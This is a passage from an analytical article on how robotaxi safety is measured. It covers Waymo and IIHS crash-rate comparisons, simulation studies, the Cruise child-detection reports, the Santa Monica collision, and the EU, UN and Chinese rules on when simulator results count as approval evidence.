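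Waymo also adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Crashes are more frequent late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little, and none of the cities gets much snow. The comparison counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, so if one of its cars made another driver swerve into a third vehicle, the crash would not appear. The same rule applies to human drivers in the police data.

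The comparison group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is the right group for testing whether replacing today's drivers would reduce crashes. It does not show how Waymo compares with a sober driver who is watching the road. Waymo uses such a driver as a reference in its simulations (NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), but there is no real-world crash rate to compare because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

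The benefit also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404, a reduction of 96 per cent. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, a reduction of only 48 per cent. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Other drivers may cause many of them, but the data do not show who was at fault. If the cars sometimes brake when drivers behind do not expect it, the resulting crashes would fall into this category.

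### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It used the crash reports that companies had to file with NHTSA between 2021 and 2024, which then included very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant cases, then judged from each description whether an ordinary person would have called the police. They judged that this was so for only 22 per cent of the remaining 736 crashes.

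Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers. For injury crashes the reduction was 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

The large reduction in injuries is well supported, but the exact percentage for any one city is less certain. The institute found 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The institute's figure for the city includes crashes without injuries, while Waymo's covers more recent driving. Part of the gap may also come from Waymo's adjustments, which put the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles.

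Outsiders can check much of this work because Waymo publishes the report number of every crash it counts, the miles driven in each city and the data behind its location adjustment. Its method follows *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper in which Kusano, Scanlon and other Waymo researchers analyzed the first 56.7 million miles. The mileage is harder to verify because no law requires companies to report it.

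### Simulated drivers in reconstructed crashes

Waymo has also used simulation to estimate its software's effect on fatal crashes, which are too rare for a direct comparison. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver at a time with the Waymo software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

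The first result is less impressive than it sounds because people who start fatal crashes have often run a red light, driven too fast or drunk too much, and software that obeys traffic law will not do the same. The second result is more informative because the software had to react to somebody else's error. That result's accuracy depends on how well investigators could establish each vehicle's speed and path, and outsiders cannot rerun the reconstructions with Waymo's software.

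A study of this kind also leaves out crashes that a human driver would not have had. If H is the number of human crashes over some distance, a the share that the software avoids and C the number of new crashes it causes, the total with the software is

N = (1 − a) · H + C

Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes, and an automated system would avoid 90 per cent of them but have 20 new ones. Its total, N, is then 30. Reconstructions of the human crashes would suggest a reduction of 90 per cent, while the road record would show 70 per cent. Only driving in ordinary traffic, real or simulated, can reveal the new crashes, C, and a simulation can reveal only those its designers have made possible.

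In June 2026, Waymo presented a virtual human driver called ReD, which it likened to a behavioural crash dummy (Dent, 2026, *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*). A physical dummy gives engineers a standard body for measuring the force of an impact, and a virtual driver can give them a standard set of reactions to compare with their software's. The comparison is only as fair as the modelled reactions are realistic. If the virtual driver takes 1.2 seconds to brake where real attentive drivers take 0.9, the software looks better than it should in every test.

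### Cruise's simulations involving children

The case of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, shows how little the public may learn from a private simulation. In autumn 2023, The Intercept reported on the company's internal safety concerns. According to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*, Cruise acknowledged that its software had trouble tracking children at the roadside in simulations. The company said it had resolved the problem during testing but did not explain how.

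The Intercept also described a test drive in which a Cruise car recognised a child-sized dummy but still hit it with a mirror at 28 mph (45 km/h). This was a system-level failure, and the car would have passed a test of its perception network alone.

A Cruise spokesperson said that a potential collision with a child could occur once every 300 million miles, that the company had since improved on this, and that its cars had never hit a child on the road. The lack of collisions on the road does little to support the estimate. By the rule of three, confirming a rate below one in 300 million miles takes 900 million miles without a collision. Ten million miles without one would be compatible with a collision every 3.3 million miles, about 90 times the rate Cruise gave. The estimate must therefore have come mainly from modelling. The spokesperson did not say how often children step out in front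 of the cars, how often the software missed them in simulation, or how closely the simulated children resembled real ones, all of which an outsider would need to know to check the estimate.

Public records could not fill the gap. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2023 after incidents of Cruise cars "encroaching on pedestrians present in or entering roadways" (Laing and Welch, 2023, *Federal regulators are investigating whether Cruise robotaxis are risky to pedestrians*). The agency said the total number of relevant incidents was unknown. 404 Media's *Feds Have No Idea How Many Times Cruise Driverless Cars Hit Pedestrians* attributes this partly to people having no easy way to report unsafe driving by autonomous vehicles. In one case, a bystander posted a video online of a Cruise car accelerating into a crosswalk while two women and two children were on it, the kind of encounter that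 leaves no crash report if nobody gets hurt.

California suspended Cruise's driverless operations the same autumn over a different matter, an allegation that the company had withheld footage of one of its cars hitting a pedestrian.

### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to a preliminary account published in March by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, she got out of a car in a queue at a stop sign and crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV in front (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian*, 2026). The Waymo was travelling in the opposite direction at 17 mph. She had minor injuries.

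Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to the company's peer-reviewed model. The post does not give the model's inputs. For a rough calculation, suppose the car and the human driver brake equally hard, at 7 metres per second squared, and the car's contact speed was 6 mph. The human driver's contact speed then depends only on how much later they start to brake.

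| Human starts braking later by | Speed at contact |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 6 mph |
| 0.1 s | 9 mph |
| 0.2 s | 12 mph |
| 0.3 s | 14 mph |
| 0.4 s | 16 mph |

Waymo is in effect claiming that an attentive person would have braked about three tenths of a second later than the software, which is plausible. Checking this would require knowing when the girl became visible, when the car began to brake, and what reaction time the model used.

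The comparison also assumes that the human would have been driving at 17 mph. With constant braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over the same distance, here by 17² − 6² = 253. A car travelling at √253 ≈ 15.9 mph or less would therefore have stopped before it reached her, whatever the braking rate. A 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before the crash site, where the limit was 25 mph. On this estimate, a car that had kept to 15 mph after leaving the zone would not have hit her.

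In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. A model of emergency braking cannot be used to judge this, because it begins when the child appears, and the car's speed was set before then. Attentive drivers would have differed on whether to slow down beside a line of cars dropping off children.

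Outsiders know more about this case than about Cruise's simulations. The NTSB had video from the car and from a school camera, and it confirmed the travelling speed and the location. Its preliminary account does not give the speed at contact, and the cause was still under investigation. NHTSA's first summary said the child came from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB account places the SUV in a queue of waiting cars. This difference matters for any reconstruction because the SUV's position determines when the girl came into view.

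### The European Union's requirements for virtual tests

The EU has some of the most detailed rules on when a simulation counts as evidence. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs type approval for fully automated driving systems. Type approval is the official permission a manufacturer needs before selling a type of vehicle. The regulation covers vehicles that operate in predefined areas, on fixed routes or in car parks. The Commission has since amended it, most recently in a version dated 24 March 2026, but the details below are from the original text.

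Approval may draw on simulation, track tests and road tests, but "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, as far as they apply to the conditions for which the vehicle is designed. It chooses the combinations of parameters itself, so a manufacturer cannot prepare for one exact version. The tests include:

- a stationary pedestrian target, and one that crosses the lane at 5 km/h;
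- a cyclist target crossing at 15 km/h;
- vehicles that cut in, including some cases in which a collision is unavoidable;
- a harmless object such as a manhole cover or small branch, for which the car must not brake harder than 5 metres per second squared.

The last test guards against an agent that brakes for everything. The minimum set is also undemanding in its pedestrian tests. The speed of 5 km/h is a normal walking pace, and only two of the required pedestrians start out of sight. One is moving in a parking facility, and the other is a stationary target that comes into view when the vehicle ahead swerves away. The required cases do not include a child running out between cars on a street, as in Santa Monica, although the authority can add it. Simulation is useful here because it can cover many versions of such a crossing, if the authority accepts the simulator.

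For that, the manufacturer has to pass a credibility assessment. The regulation lists five properties: what the simulator can do, how closely it reproduces measured data, whether its code and data are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the purpose. In practice, the manufacturer must

1. store every version of the simulator that produced evidence, and trace each result to its version and set-up;
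2. document the data behind the models and how engineers fitted the models to them;
3. check the code for errors and estimate the numerical error in the calculations;
4. find out which inputs affect the results most, and calibrate those with particular care;
5. measure the spread of any model with random elements, and be able to repeat a run exactly;
6. compare simulated with physical results on suitable measures, such as detection rate, position, speed or the moment when braking starts.

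The regulation sets no numerical limit for the difference between simulated and physical results, but the manufacturer has to justify that its tolerance is "acceptable for the test objective". A single accuracy figure for a whole simulator would not be enough, because the same error can invalidate one result and not another. In the crosswalk example, a simulated car at 50 km/h stopped 9 metres before reaching a pedestrian. If track tests show that the simulator can understate stopping distance by up to 5 metres, that pass still holds. If the simulated car had stopped only 2 metres away, the same error would mean that a real car could hit the pedestrian.

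The assessment validates the simulator only for a defined range of uses. For example, a toolchain might qualify for simulating cut-ins on dry roads but not pedestrians in rain.

This flexibility also leaves much to judgement. The manufacturer selects the measures and the validation scenarios, and the authority reviews the documentation. However, the authority may not replace the manufacturer's judgement of its simulation team's competence with its own.

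### The UN's global rules and China's standard

In June 2026, the UN's forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show compliance through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human, which is a higher standard than the average human driver in Waymo's comparison, because that average includes people who are drunk or asleep.

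There are two legal texts with almost the same technical content. The forum established the Global Technical Regulation on 24 June by a consensus vote that included the EU, China, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Countries then have to bring it into their own law. The second text, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. UN News expected the new rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, but this regulation will take longer. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will be adopted at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

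Both texts centre on a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, supported by evidence that includes simulation results. A late amendment, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a reading of the draft from March, notes that authorities would judge whether the test environments are suitable and could demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. How strictly they will do so is still open, and the guidance on interpreting the rules was still a draft in mid-2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

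China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, in August 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative said during the UN negotiations that the national rules were based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. That description suggests a similar mix of virtual, track and road tests, but it doesn't specify how closely a simulation must match physical results. 肖 reports that a draft revision of China's road traffic law would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations that occur while a car is driving itself.

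In the same interview, Sifakis said he preferred this approach to the American one, in which companies mostly publish their own statistics and have no clear rule for proving safety. The new rules partly answer this criticism because they require an argument that an authority can inspect. Sifakis's main objection is the lack of a coverage criterion, which the new rules do not supply.

### Whether a result from CARLA would count

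The EU regulation's requirements apply to any virtual toolchain, and it does not prescribe a simulator. If a manufacturer uses products from outside its own team, it must explain why it trusts their quality. The UN amendment also covers every toolchain a manufacturer uses, so an application under either set of rules could include results from CARLA. Whether this is also true in China depends on the detailed provisions of its standard.

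A score on the CARLA Leaderboard or Bench2Drive would not be enough for approval, because it describes a research agent in a generic car rather than the particular vehicle and software being approved. The manufacturer would have to run its own driving software in CARLA, with models of its own sensors and car. It would also have to use one version of CARLA throughout, make its runs repeatable, and add a measured delay to account for computing time.

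Most of the work would be comparing the simulation with physical tests. CARLA's simplified default radar would hardly be adequate for testing a car that relies on radar. The manufacturer could replace it with a better model or limit the simulation to tests whose results don't depend on radar. It would also need track measurements of braking, steering and pedestrian detection.

Fremont and colleagues' experiment with a Lincoln on a test track is the right kind of comparison, but 23 runs of seven cases are too few. If a manufacturer ran 60 independent, randomly chosen cases both in simulation and on a track, and the verdicts always agreed, the rule of three would put the rate of disagreement below 5 per cent for cases of that kind. A single unexplained case in which the simulated car stopped and the physical one did not would weaken the claim considerably. Even complete agreement would not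 replace the tests that an EU authority must conduct or witness.

### What road records add, and where they are thin

Road records cover what happens to cars in service, whether or not anyone thought to simulate it, including dirty sensors, odd behaviour by other people, help from remote staff and crashes that no human driver would have. They also show how often different situations actually occur, which developers have to assume when they calculate a crash rate from simulation. If a simulator predicts one injury crash per million miles in a city and the cars have one every three million, the developers know that something in the model is wrong.

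But Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its software and hardware, and an update may drive differently. Over 10 million miles, average human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes, so if a new version became as dangerous as they are, the change would soon be visible. They would have only about two crashes with a serious injury over that distance, and a version no safer than they are would have about a 12 per cent chance of having none. Waymo therefore has to decide on a release before the new version has driven enough miles to measure rare and severe outcomes, and it relies on simulation and track tests to make that decision.

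Dividing the record by place also leaves too few crashes for a reliable comparison. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the Atlanta area, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet with the same crash rate would have a 15 per cent chance of having none. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths alone. Seven injured pedestrians in all are also too few to show whether the cars are equally good with children and adults, or by day and by night.

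Even a basic comparison is impossible for the other robotaxi companies. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars, but neither company published the mileage needed to calculate crash rates.
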